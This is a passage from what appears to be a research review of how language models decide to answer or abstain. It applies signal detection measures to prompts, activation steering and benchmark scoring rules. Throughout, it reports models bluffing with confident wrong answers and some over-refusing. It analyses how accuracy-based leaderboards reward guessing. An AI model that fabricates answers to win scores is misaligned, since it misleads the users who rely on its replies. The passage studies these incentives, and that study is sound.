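| | Mild | 1.79 | +0.34 | 71% | 11% |
| | Strong | 1.77 | +0.65 | 59% | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 1.49 | −0.85 | 95% | 54% |
| | Mild | 1.72 | −0.42 | 90% | 33% |
| | Strong | 1.90 | −0.24 | 88% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | None | 1.32 | −0.76 | 92% | 54% |
| | Mild | 1.35 | −0.38 | 86% | 38% |
| | Strong | 1.80 | −0.40 | 90% | 31% |

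Claude Opus 4.7 behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. Its threshold rose by 0.66 while d′ stayed within 0.06 of its starting value. Because the threshold was already near the midpoint, the extra caution reduced the share of pairs in which it handled both tasks correctly from 59% to 51%. The same share rose from 40% to 63% for Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act.

Gemini's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, which *AgentAbstain* interprets as some added discrimination. Unequal variance could also explain the rise, because with a slope below 1, d′ increases as a model becomes more cautious even if its ROC curve stays the same. Gemini's three points lie close to a single line with a slope of about 0.5. This is only slightly below the lowest slope in the March temperature study, 0.52, so the prompts may have only moved Gemini along one curve.

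A shift in threshold alone does not explain the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. When the strong instruction replaced the mild one, the model carried out more of the tasks it should have and fewer of those it shouldn't have. Moving along a single ROC curve always trades one kind of error for the other, so the list of checks seems to have helped the model recognise problems. With 263 pairs, part of the difference may be due to chance.

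### System prompts and safety refusals

Safety refusals provide a large test of what prompts can change, although they don't come from a lack of knowledge. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026) gave 13 models harmful requests and harmless ones that look dangerous. It varied the system prompt across eight priorities, such as answering, refusing or asking for clarification, and across three levels of detail.

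When answering counts as the yes response, c averaged −0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and −0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing. Every model had a higher c under the refusal prompts. More detailed instructions also raised c, from −0.51 to −0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

The prompt's priority explained 29% of the variation in c and 8% in d′, after accounting for the other factors. These percentages exaggerate the contrast. Average d′ ranged from at least 2.25 to 2.46 across the eight priorities, a spread of about 0.2, compared with 0.25 for c. Because c averages two z values and d′ subtracts one from the other, c has about half the random error of d′ for the same data, so a shift of a given size is easier to detect in c. The direction of the changes in c was consistent across models, which is better evidence than the percentages that prompts mainly affect the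 threshold.

The data have other weaknesses. Three of the models, including GPT-6 Astra, received only 28 to 30 requests each. A small model labelled the replies without access to the requests, and a human rater agreed with the final labels on 72 of 105 replies.

### Moving the threshold inside a model

Dong and colleagues (October 2026) changed models' internal activations directly, rather than through the prompt. In their diagnostic, FlipAct, a model judges whether using a tool makes sense in a given state, such as running a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule scores how much closer the tool would bring the room to normal. The slope of the model's yes-rate against this score stands in for d′, and the crossing point stands in for c.

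The researchers first found a direction in each model's activations that distinguished its yes answers from its no answers. They then steered the model by adding this direction to its activations as it ran. On a separate tool-calling benchmark, steering lowered the c of Mistral-Small-24B from 0.39 to −0.13 and raised the share of cases in which it called a tool from 37% to 55%. These results are weak evidence that d′ stays fixed, because the researchers considered only steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value.

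They got stronger evidence by training four models to imitate their own steered copies, so that the models kept the new threshold without steering. On new FlipAct questions, the threshold of Gemma-3-12B fell from 2.17 to 0.30, while its slope went from 0.36 to 0.35. None of the four slopes changed significantly, although for two models the data were too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. On five other benchmarks, AUC calculated from answer probabilities changed by less than 0.02 for every model.

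Much of the shift was a greater preference for the word "yes". On benchmarks with yes-or-no answers, models trained to imitate a copy that simply favoured "yes" shifted at least as far as models trained to imitate steered copies. On two benchmarks without yes-or-no answers, the models trained on steered copies shifted further, so their training had also affected the decision to act.

Training on correct answers, by contrast, raised the slope by 0.5 to 1.2 and accuracy by 17 to 24 percentage points, and it moved the threshold close to zero. The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks.

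### Stated expectations

Telling an observer how common the signal is should move only the threshold. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested this with six open base models and their post-trained versions. The models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and one sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI-written texts as 20%, 50% or 80%. All the information needed for the judgement was in the text, so recall of facts played no part.

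Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 combinations of model, text collection and answer order. The threshold moved by 1.19 on average, and whenever it moved, it moved toward "AI" when the stated share was higher. In 24 combinations it did not move, because the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts. The average change in d′ was 0.14, with no consistent direction.

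That change is small, but it isn't only noise. The 95% interval for the change in d′ excluded zero in 28 of the 72 combinations, and chance alone would produce about four. In the 14 combinations where the model gave a real mixture of answers, the interval excluded zero in three, and the average change was 0.10. Swapping the order of the two answer options changed d′ by 0.16 and c by 0.78.

The models also shifted by the wrong amount. An ideal observer would shift the log-odds of its answer by 2.77 between the two prompts. The base models shifted too little, by 0.2 to 1.4, and five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by 3.7 to 10.9. So a manipulation can act mainly on the threshold without setting it where an ideal observer would.

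The risk attached to an answer can also move the threshold. Servajean and Servajean told GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 that one of two classifications carried a high risk. All three models shifted c in the direction that fitted the stated risk.

### Which changes come closest to a pure threshold shift?

Only a cut-off applied to confidence scores after a model has answered is guaranteed to move the threshold without changing discrimination. The answers and scores are fixed by then, so a stricter cut-off can only select a different point on the same ROC curve. Adding a constant to the score of one answer word has the same effect on a yes-or-no question. Dong and colleagues found that such a constant, chosen with 50 labelled examples, did as well as steering on nearly every benchmark they tested.

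Among changes to a model's own behaviour, training on a steered copy comes closest to moving the threshold alone, because AUC stayed almost constant on several benchmarks. Stated expectations and general instructions to be careful come next. They usually move the threshold several times as far as d′, but the change in d′ varies between models and is sometimes larger than chance would explain. Instructions that tell a model what to check can improve discrimination, as they seem to have done for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A new model version can change both the threshold and discrimination, and temperature also changes how many answers are right.

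None of these experiments is the most direct test of the prediction for abstention on factual questions. That test would collect one set of forced answers from each model, then repeat the questions in several runs, changing only the reason to abstain. If a model's points all fell on one ROC curve, the prompts would have moved only its threshold. An obvious way to change the reason is to vary the penalty for wrong answers stated in the prompt. The wording would need a control, because *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) shows that naming a reply such as "I abstain" can raise abstention by itself.

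### Comparing models when d′ depends on the prompt

Changing the prompt can change d′ enough to reverse the ranking of two models, so a ranking measured with one prompt may not hold with another. On *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash has a lower d′ than Claude Opus 4.7 without an added instruction (1.49 against 1.73), but a higher d′ with the strong instruction (1.90 against 1.77).

The software around an agent matters as well. When *AgentAbstain* moved Opus 4.7 from Anthropic's agent software to another program, its rate of correct abstention rose from 79% to 92%, and its rate of correctly completing tasks fell from 76% to 70%. The two setups also ran on different cloud services, so the software may not be the only cause.

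Using the same prompt for every model removes one source of error, but the models can still have different thresholds for answering. With a slope of 0.6, points on the same curve with false-alarm rates of 10% and 50% differ in d′ by about 0.5, which is more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Comparing d_a or AUC avoids this problem.

Even these measures can rank models differently if the points are badly spaced. In the March temperature study, Mistral had a higher d_a than the instruction-tuned Llama-3 at a temperature of 1, but a lower AUC. Cacioli accepted the d_a result and described Mistral as the more capable discriminator. In the July reanalysis, both measures are higher for Llama-3.

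The prompt's effect on d′ also gives a rough standard for how large a difference between models has to be to be meaningful. Laubrock found that post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average in judgements of authorship, only about twice the change caused by swapping the answer options. He therefore averaged d′ over both option orders and compared model versions only on identical prompts. A difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two models, each tested with one prompt, could disappear with a different wording, however many questions the benchmark contains.

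## Which scoring rules reward bluffing, and which reward over-refusal?

In theory, payoffs determine where a model should set its threshold for answering, and a benchmark's scoring rule is a set of payoffs. For each rule, we can calculate a break-even probability, the chance of being right above which answering improves the expected score. A rule rewards bluffing if this probability is lower than the stakes in real use justify, and over-refusal if it is higher.

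Let p be the probability that a model's best answer to a question is right. The table compares answering that question with abstaining, with the model's other replies held fixed.

| Score | Answering improves the expected score when | Best strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p > 0 | Answer everything |
| Right answers minus L points per wrong answer | p > L/(1 + L) | Answer above a fixed threshold |
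| Net score (L = 1) | p > 1/2 | Answer when more likely right than wrong |
| SimpleQA's F-score (F) | p > F/2 | Answer above a threshold that is always under 1/2 |
| Accuracy among attempted questions | p > the model's current accuracy on attempted questions | Answer only the surest question |
| Wrong answers among all questions | Never | Answer nothing |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Never | Answer nothing |

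### Accuracy and fixed penalties

Under accuracy, an answer earns p points on average and an abstention earns 0, so any chance of being right makes answering worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses L points, the average score for answering is p − L(1 − p). This is positive when p exceeds

t = L/(1 + L)

The threshold is 50% when the penalty L is 1, 75% when L is 3 and 90% when L is 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues pairs the 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3, the value in their 2026 paper.) The net score, which Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience and Anthropic used for Claude Opus 4.6, sets L = 1.

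Kalai and colleagues credit C. K. Chow with the idea of setting a confidence threshold based on penalties. In 1970, Chow analysed recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. Under Chow's rule, the system rejects an input when the probability of its most likely label is too low to justify the risk of an error.

A benchmark can create the same incentive as a penalty for wrong answers by giving partial credit for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention t and a wrong answer 0, answering has the higher expected score when the probability of being right, p, is greater than t. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns the scores into 1, 0 and −L, where L = t/(1 − t). Giving an abstention 75% of the credit for a right answer is therefore equivalent to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer.

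On a multiple-choice question with k options, a blind guess has a 1/k chance of being right, so its average score is zero if wrong answers lose 1/(k − 1) points, which is a third of a point with four options. A smaller penalty would make blind guesses at birthdays lose points on average, but a model that had narrowed the date down to two candidates would still gain by guessing.

### The F-score's moving threshold

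SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted ones. If a model attempts T of N questions and gets R right, this simplifies to

F = 2R/(N + T)

One more attempt adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, 2p to the numerator. The fraction rises if 2p is greater than F, so the threshold for guessing is p = F/2, which is below one half unless the model answers every question correctly. Wei and colleagues are therefore right that a model scoring below 50% should guess whenever it is at least 50% sure, but the exact threshold is lower.

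GPT-4o had an F-score of 38.4%, so any answer with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised it. For Claude 3 Haiku, with an F-score of 8.2%, the threshold was about 4%. The F-score acts like a penalty of L = F/(2 − F), which is about 0.24 for GPT-4o and 0.04 for Claude 3 Haiku. It therefore rewards weaker models for guesses that are less likely to be right.

### Scores that reward silence

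The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that were not fully right. Replacing a refusal with a wrong answer raises the rate by increasing the numerator. Replacing a refusal with a right answer reduces the denominator, which also raises the rate unless the model has made no errors. Model B from the opening example has a rate of 23%, which would rise to 25% if it correctly answered the five questions on which it over-refused.

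Dividing wrong answers by all questions avoids this odd result, because a right answer then leaves the rate unchanged. But a wrong answer still raises the rate, so a model can't improve it by answering. Accuracy on attempted questions has a similar flaw. An answer that is less certain than the model's average lowers this accuracy, so a model can keep raising it by dropping its least certain answer, until only the most certain one is left.

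These rates are still useful for describing a model, but they become misleading when a developer or leaderboard treats one of them alone as the target.

### The same models in a different order

If each wrong answer loses L points, model A (40 right and 60 wrong) scores 40 − 60L, and model B (35 right and 15 wrong) scores 35 − 15L. B scores higher when 45L > 5, which means L > 1/9.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Model A | Model B | Always abstaining |
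|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0 | 40 | 35 | 0 |
| 1/9 | 10% | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | −140 | −10 | 0 |

The two models score equally at a threshold of 10%, because A answers 50 questions that B leaves blank and gets five of them right. A is better only for someone who would accept nine more false statements to get one more true one. At L = 3, both models score below one that never answers, though B comes close.

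The order also changes with real models. Kalai and colleagues tested four models on SimpleQA using their consistency check, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. The prompt did not mention scoring.

| Model | Accuracy, without and with the check | Net score, without and with the check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.43, 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.05, 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.02, 0.21 |
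| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.07, 0.14 |

A developer would reject the check for all four models based on accuracy alone, but adopt it for all four based on the net score. For GPT-5, the check removed about 30 wrong answers and 7 right ones per hundred questions, so it improves the net score if the penalty per wrong answer is above about 0.23. For the other three models, that threshold is between about 0.3 and 0.5.

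### The best threshold for a given penalty

A model in a signal detection task doesn't observe p directly. It has evidence x, and p depends both on how strong that evidence is and on how many answers the model knows. By Bayes' rule, with K as forced-answer accuracy,

p/(1 − p) = K/(1 − K) × (likelihood of x if right)/(likelihood of x if wrong)

Answering raises the expected score when p/(1 − p) is greater than L. The likelihood ratio must therefore be greater than L × (1 − K)/K, the penalty multiplied by the odds that the model doesn't know the answer. That product is the β in the earlier formula for the best threshold, c* = ln(β)/d′. The formula follows because the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d′ times x when the curves have equal variance and x is measured from the midpoint between them.

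Used in reverse, the formula gives the penalty at which a model's actual threshold would be optimal. GPT-5-mini has a d′ of about 1.25, a c of about 0 and a K of 21.8%. At c = 0 the likelihood ratio is 1, so the model answers questions even when its chance of being right is as low as 21.8%. That threshold would be optimal if a wrong answer lost only 0.28 points.

As an illustration, suppose GPT-5-mini could move its threshold freely without changing d′ or its answers.

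| Penalty L | Best threshold c* | Right | Wrong | Best score per question | Score with actual threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Answer everything | 21.8% | 78.2% | +0.22 | +0.16 |
| 1 | +1.0 | 7.5% | 3.9% | +0.04 | −0.05 |
| 3 | +1.9 | 2.2% | 0.5% | +0.01 | −0.46 |
| 9 | +2.8 | 0.3% | 0.03% | +0.001 | −1.71 |

GPT-5-mini's net score is below 0 at its actual threshold, so it would do better to abstain on every question, which scores 0. It would do better still to answer about 11% of the questions instead of 37%, but the score would be only slightly above 0 because its knowledge and discrimination leave it few answers that are worth the risk. At L = 9, even the best threshold scores almost 0, so a penalty that high could hardly distinguish this model from one that never answers.

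These figures depend on the assumption of equal variance. If the z-transformed ROC curve passes through the same observed point with a slope of 0.8, meaning that evidence varies more for right answers than for wrong ones, the best net score is about +0.05. With a slope of 1.2, it is about +0.02. The best net score is still positive in both cases, but it is more than twice as large with the lower slope.

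Unequal variance also complicates the decision rule. The wider curve is higher than the narrower one at both extremes, so the likelihood ratio no longer rises steadily with the evidence. With a slope below 1, an ideal observer would also answer when the evidence was extremely weak. Evidence that weak is so rare in this example that a single threshold is enough.

### Why abstaining never pays under right-or-wrong grading

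Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response to a grader that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else. The model may be as uncertain as it likes about which answer is right. Their argument has three steps:

1. The set of plausible responses is finite, and the grader accepts at least one response that is not an abstention.
2. The probabilities that the individual responses are right must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one of them is greater than 0.
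3. That response has a positive expected score, while every abstention scores 0.

If a model knows nothing about a person's birthday, some date still has at least a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing that date has an expected score of at least 1/365, compared with 0 for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues add that the same holds for models with a search tool, because guessing still has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing.

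The proof depends on both of its assumptions about grading, so it does not apply to benchmarks in which "I don't know" can be the correct answer. For example, BBQ tests for bias with questions such as who probably planted a bomb, when the model is told only that two people of different religions ran from the scene. The proof also does not show how large the incentive to guess is. Guessing a birthday gains less than 0.3% of a point on average, while guessing between two remaining candidates gains half a point.

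### Which benchmarks give credit for abstaining?

To find out how common such grading is, Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used by four influential leaderboards in June 2025. They chose the benchmarks for their prominence rather than at random. One of the leaderboards, the Open LLM Leaderboard, had already stopped updating, but they included it because it had been influential.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Credit for "I don't know" |
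|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro | Expert and academic multiple-choice questions | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | None |
| BBH, MuSR | Reasoning | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | None |
| WildBench | Replies to real users' requests | Slight |

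The credit WildBench gives for "I don't know" may not discourage bluffing. Its graders use a 10-point scale on which an unhelpful reply gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could score below a made-up answer. A language model used as the grader may also accept a long wrong answer, which would reward bluffing further.

Giving a failed attempt the same score as an abstention matters more on some tests than on others. IFEval sets tasks such as writing a summary without commas, where a model has no need to abstain. But SWE-bench gives a software patch that fails its tests the same score as no patch, even though the failed patch can do more harm.

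Because most of these scores reward guessing, Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination benchmarks can solve the problem. They contrast abstention with a chatbot's habit of opening replies with "Certainly". A single test can discourage that habit, since dropping it doesn't lower a model's scores on other benchmarks. A model that starts abstaining may score higher on one hallucination test but lower on nearly all other benchmarks.

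Since that review, Artificial Analysis has added AA-Omniscience to its wider intelligence index, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis describes no credit for declining to answer in the index's other eight evaluations. One of these uses a refined set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where an abstention still scores the same as a wrong answer.

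Combining the two parts creates another moving threshold. A right answer adds to the accuracy part but also raises the hallucination rate, by shrinking its denominator. For a model with accuracy a and hallucination rate h, answering one more question pays when

p > 1/(3 − 2a − h)

The threshold for answering is one third for a model that has answered nothing, and about 58% for Gemini 4 Carbon, which has an accuracy of about 59% and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 has an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of about 70%. Replacing one of its abstentions with a right answer would barely change its index score, because a higher hallucination rate would offset the higher accuracy, though it would gain a good deal by withholding wrong answers.

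A model that abstained on every question would earn 5 of the 15 percentage points available for AA-Omniscience. Model A, with 40% right and 60% wrong, would earn 4. Version 4 of the index rewarded abstaining more. The two parts of AA-Omniscience then had equal weights of 6.25%, as VentureBeat reported, so a model that abstained on every question would have earned half the points. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which led AA-Omniscience at the time with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, earned about a third.

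Artificial Analysis also runs a legal benchmark, outside the index, on which any material hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero. This discourages adding a doubtful detail to otherwise good work, but it is not a penalty in the sense used here, because no score falls below zero. A model that is likely to fail the task anyway loses nothing by inventing an answer. It also loses nothing by guessing a detail that the task requires, because it must meet every criterion to pass.

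Ravikumar reviewed four benchmarks in September 2026 and found that none rewards abstaining. On the two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, a random guess earns 0.25 on average. None of the four, which he calls dominant, is in the current Artificial Analysis index, but his conclusion about grading holds better for the newer tests in that index than his examples suggest.

### How large should the penalty be?

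Nearly everyone in this debate agrees that a wrong answer should score below an abstention, but not on how far below. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which implies that L is greater than 0 but doesn't specify its size. In a talk on his work with Kalai and colleagues, Santosh Vempala proposed making the score for a wrong answer "as negative as you want".

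Wei and colleagues had already suggested replacing the F-score with a penalty for wrong answers, though they called any particular value somewhat arbitrary. With their example penalty of L = 9, a model scores above 0 only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right, and none of the eight models they tested reached that level.

Jackson and colleagues set L at 1 for AA-Omniscience. They acknowledge that a model that always abstained would score 0 and have ranked fourth of the 36 models in their launch results. They considered this a minor problem because every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions. But a small model, MiniCPM5-1B, later had a hallucination rate of 1%, which makes it more plausible that a model would abstain on nearly every question.

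Kalai and colleagues object to using a single penalty for all errors because the harm from an error depends on how the answer is used and on the error itself. For example, overstating an elevator's capacity is worse than understating it. A penalty that reflected these differences would have to vary between questions, applications and groups of users, which they consider impractical.

A fixed penalty also favours models whose confidence threshold for answering happens to suit it. For example, three hypothetical models, X, Y and Z, would each get 40 of 100 questions right if forced to answer them all. X and Y are equally good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and Z is better than both.

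| Model | d′ | c | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.82 | +0.22 | 30 | **22** | 7 |
| Y | 1.82 | +0.83 | 21 | 19 | **14** |
| Z | 2.20 | −0.50 | **38** | 21 | −12 |

Each model scores highest at one penalty. If Z could adjust its threshold to the penalty, it would score highest at every penalty, with 27 at L = 1 and 20 at L = 3. The fixed threshold hides Z's better discrimination, and a leaderboard that uses the net score would rank X first.

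An evaluation can score the same answers at a range of penalties, so that readers can look up the score at the penalty that suits their use. Each model's score is the number of right answers minus L times the number of wrong ones, so plotting it against the penalty L gives a straight line. The line contains no more information than the two counts, however, and it doesn't show what Z could score with a better threshold.

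Kalai and colleagues prefer an open rubric, in which the penalty is part of the question. Each model can then choose a different threshold for each value of L, and one model can be best at all of them. National exams, including India's engineering and medical entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT, have long had openly stated penalties for wrong answers. Even an arbitrary or random penalty is fair to everyone taking the test if they are told what it is. But the result also depends on whether models follow the stated rule. And as Kalai and colleagues accept, real users rarely state a penalty, so a test without a stated penalty is closer to ordinary use.

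Reporting forced-answer accuracy, discrimination and the threshold separately avoids the need to choose a penalty. Readers can use these three quantities to estimate a model's score for any L, both at its present threshold and at the best one. This requires a second run with forced answers and some assumptions about the shape of the ROC curve. It also doesn't produce a ranking, which Wei and colleagues consider valuable even when the single number behind it is imperfect. If a leaderboard needs a ranking, stating a penalty and reporting the three quantities beside the score seems the best compromise, because readers can then see whether a model leads through knowledge, discrimination or a threshold that happens to suit the penalty.

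### Do benchmark scores shape how models behave?

These derivations show what a model would do if it maximised its score. Real models may not do so, since no model receives its leaderboard score while it is answering. Kalai and colleagues argue that scores influence models indirectly, because developers use benchmark results to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so are less likely to keep a method that reduces hallucination but lowers accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' consistency check lowered accuracy for all four models, which shows how this could happen, but not that any developer has rejected a method for this reason.

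Differences between models suggest that other influences can outweigh the incentive to guess created by accuracy-based leaderboards. In the 2024 results from Wei and colleagues, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet abstained on 75% of SimpleQA questions, while GPT-4o-mini abstained on 0.9%, even though their developers faced much the same leaderboards. Rates also varied within OpenAI, whose o1-mini abstained on 28.5%. Accuracy scoring doesn't reward abstention, so something else in the models' development must have led them to abstain.

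Kalai and colleagues describe models as always being in exam mode. The Claude results are evidence against a strong version of that claim, though a model that abstains on open factual questions might still guess on a multiple-choice test with no option to abstain.

The reward used in training may also cause bluffing. According to the survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), training on human preferences rewards confident replies whether or not they are right, and using language models as judges makes this worse. If that is the main cause, models would go on bluffing even if a leaderboard adopted a perfect penalty for wrong answers.

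Ravikumar argues that incentives act in three places, which are the reward during training, the choice of which model to release, and the decisions of whoever deploys it. A new scoring rule directly affects only which model developers release. It also affects training when developers train on the benchmark's questions, as they have with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. He therefore calls benchmark reform necessary but not sufficient, and accepts that training for honesty has already narrowed the gap.

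The evidence supports a more modest version of the incentive argument. Right-or-wrong grading puts developers who compete on accuracy at a disadvantage if their models abstain, and penalizing wrong answers or giving credit for abstaining would remove that disadvantage. We don't know how much more often models would then abstain, because nobody in this debate has compared models selected under one scoring rule with otherwise similar models selected under another.

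## Do models follow a scoring rule they are told?

Kalai and colleagues used open rubrics in 2026 that put the scoring rule in a note after the question. For a penalty of 3, for example, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below 75%, and that an abstention would score 75% of a right answer. For a penalty of 0, they told the model never to abstain.

If a model can control its threshold, a higher penalty should make it answer fewer questions. Model B from the opening example knows 40 of 100 answers and has a d′ of 1.82. With ideal control of its threshold, it would answer all 100 questions at a penalty of 0, about 38 at a penalty of 1, 24 at a penalty of 3 and 13 at a penalty of 9. Each run would add a point to its ROC curve. A model that answers 24 questions at every penalty isn't controlling its threshold, though it would look well adjusted in a test that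 used only a penalty of 3.

### Four frontier models under a stated rule

Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA with open rubrics. All four abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, a November 2026 study by Dongsun Moon, quotes their scores at penalties of 3 and 9, and all are below the 0 a model would get by abstaining on every question.

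The baseline is the same models' earlier results, when they were not told a scoring rule. Grok 4 got 49% of those questions right and about 47% wrong, so with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, its replies would score 0.49 − 3 × 0.47, or −0.92. The baseline columns below give each model's score calculated this way.

| Model | L = 3, replies as without a rule | L = 3, rule stated | L = 9, replies as without a rule | L = 9, rule stated |
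|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.13 | −0.05 | −1.8 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.83 | −0.31 | −3.5 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.92 | −0.17 | −3.7 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.53 | −0.20 | −2.3 | −1.01 |

The stated rule helped all four models. Grok 4 avoided about four-fifths of its expected loss at a penalty of 3, while Gemini 3 Pro changed little at a penalty of 9. Gemini had the best score at a penalty of 3 and the worst at 9, so a leaderboard that used only one of these penalties would be misleading about Gemini.

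None of the models became cautious enough. A model that answered only when it had a 90% chance of being right would be wrong on at most 10% of the questions it answered, and on a smaller share of all questions. To score −1.50 at a penalty of 9, a model must give wrong answers to at least 17% of all questions, and more if it gets any right. Claude's score implies at least 11%.

These scores don't show why the models answered too often. A model may estimate that its wrong answers are more than 90% likely to be right, in which case it is following the rule with bad estimates. Or it may have reasonable estimates but not compare them with the stated number.

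### What compliance requires

Moon calls a model compliant if it answers exactly when its own probability of being right exceeds the stated threshold. Compliance helps only if the model treats abstaining as an option, applies the threshold to a probability of being right, and has a usable estimate of that probability. A high abstention rate is evidence only that the model treats abstaining as an option.

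To test these requirements separately, Moon used 12 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different stages of training) from four fully open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The checkpoints answered 1,000 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. At a stated threshold of 75%, all 12 scored below 0, from −1.08 to −0.23.

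The OLMo 3 checkpoints reached these scores while abstaining on 48–70% of the questions, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints while abstaining on only 5–6%. When forced to answer, the checkpoints were right on 35–61% of the questions, so some of the negative scores also reflect limited knowledge.

A model can abstain often and still choose the wrong questions to answer. On 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 88% at the 75% threshold. It answered the other 24 incorrectly.

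### The offer to abstain and the stated number

Moon repeated the test on 500 of the questions, adding one line to the prompt: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the share of questions on which the models abstained.

| | No rule | t = 50% | t = 75% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, original wording | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Mean of 12 checkpoints, with the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
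| OLMo 3 (released version), original wording | 12% | 80% | 70% | 68% |
| OLMo 3 (released version), with the extra line | 58% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised mean abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.4 to 1.2). Without the line, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although the rule requires abstention to rise.

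The line has a large effect even with no scoring rule in the prompt, so it must do something other than help models apply the rule. It offers a specific way to abstain and also limits the format of the reply. Moon couldn't fully separate these effects, but a different line that only asked for a short reply lowered abstention to 9%. Giving permission to say "I don't know" without stating a threshold produced 55% abstention, more than any threshold did in the original wording. The offer to abstain therefore seems to matter more than the short format.

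With the extra line, the model already abstained on 93% of questions at the lowest threshold, so abstention had little room to rise. But this can't explain why abstention also didn't rise with the original wording. Four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the extra line, yet their abstention rose by at most 3.4 points between the lowest and highest thresholds.

Checking individual questions is a stricter test than comparing averages. A model that declines a question when it needs to be 50% sure should also decline it when it needs to be 90% sure. With the original wording, the released version of OLMo 3 was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions across five thresholds. The mean for the 12 checkpoints was 13.5%. The OLMo 2 checkpoints were inconsistent on at most 2.5%, but they hardly ever abstained, so they had few chances to be inconsistent.

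Such reversals are inconsistent with the rule if a model's confidence in its answers stays fixed. However, stating a higher threshold might itself change that confidence, and some reversals could be noise in close decisions. Moon therefore doesn't treat the 40% as a failure rate.

With the extra line, the decisions were much more consistent, and no checkpoint reversed its decision on more than 7.6% of questions. Even OLMo 3's near-total abstention would comply with the rule if the model gave almost all its answers less than a 50% chance of being right. About a third of the answers it withheld were right, so those estimates could be accurate on average, but they would barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

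### When the model is given the probability

A model may fail to follow the threshold because it has no usable estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct. To rule this out, Moon gave each checkpoint its own earlier answer to a question, stated the probability (from 20% to 95%) that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain.

The responsiveness measure compares a model's decisions at thresholds of 50% and 90%. If the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, the model should give the answer at the lower threshold and withhold it at the higher one. If it is 20%, 40% or 95%, the model should make the same decision at both. Responsiveness is the drop in the model's chance of answering from the lower threshold to the higher one for the first set of probabilities, minus the drop for the second. A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that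 ignores the threshold scores 0.

The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 (95% interval 0.034 to 0.039). The measure is strict, because even a model with the correct thresholds could score only 0.22 if its decisions changed gradually around them, or 0.05 if they changed more gradually still. But the checkpoints' thresholds were also wrong. When the correct threshold rose from 50% to 90%, the stated probability at which the released version of OLMo 3 was equally likely to answer or abstain rose only from 55% to 68%, and for the Tulu 3 checkpoints it fell.

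Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave their own assessment of the answer about as much weight as the stated probability, so their low scores may partly reflect differences between the two. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its failure to apply the threshold is clearer.

Models did better on the same comparison when the prompt mentioned a quiz question and a candidate answer but included no real question. Average responsiveness rose to 0.18, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints scored between 0.30 and 0.51. These models can partly compare two numbers, but they do so less well when their own answer is in the context.

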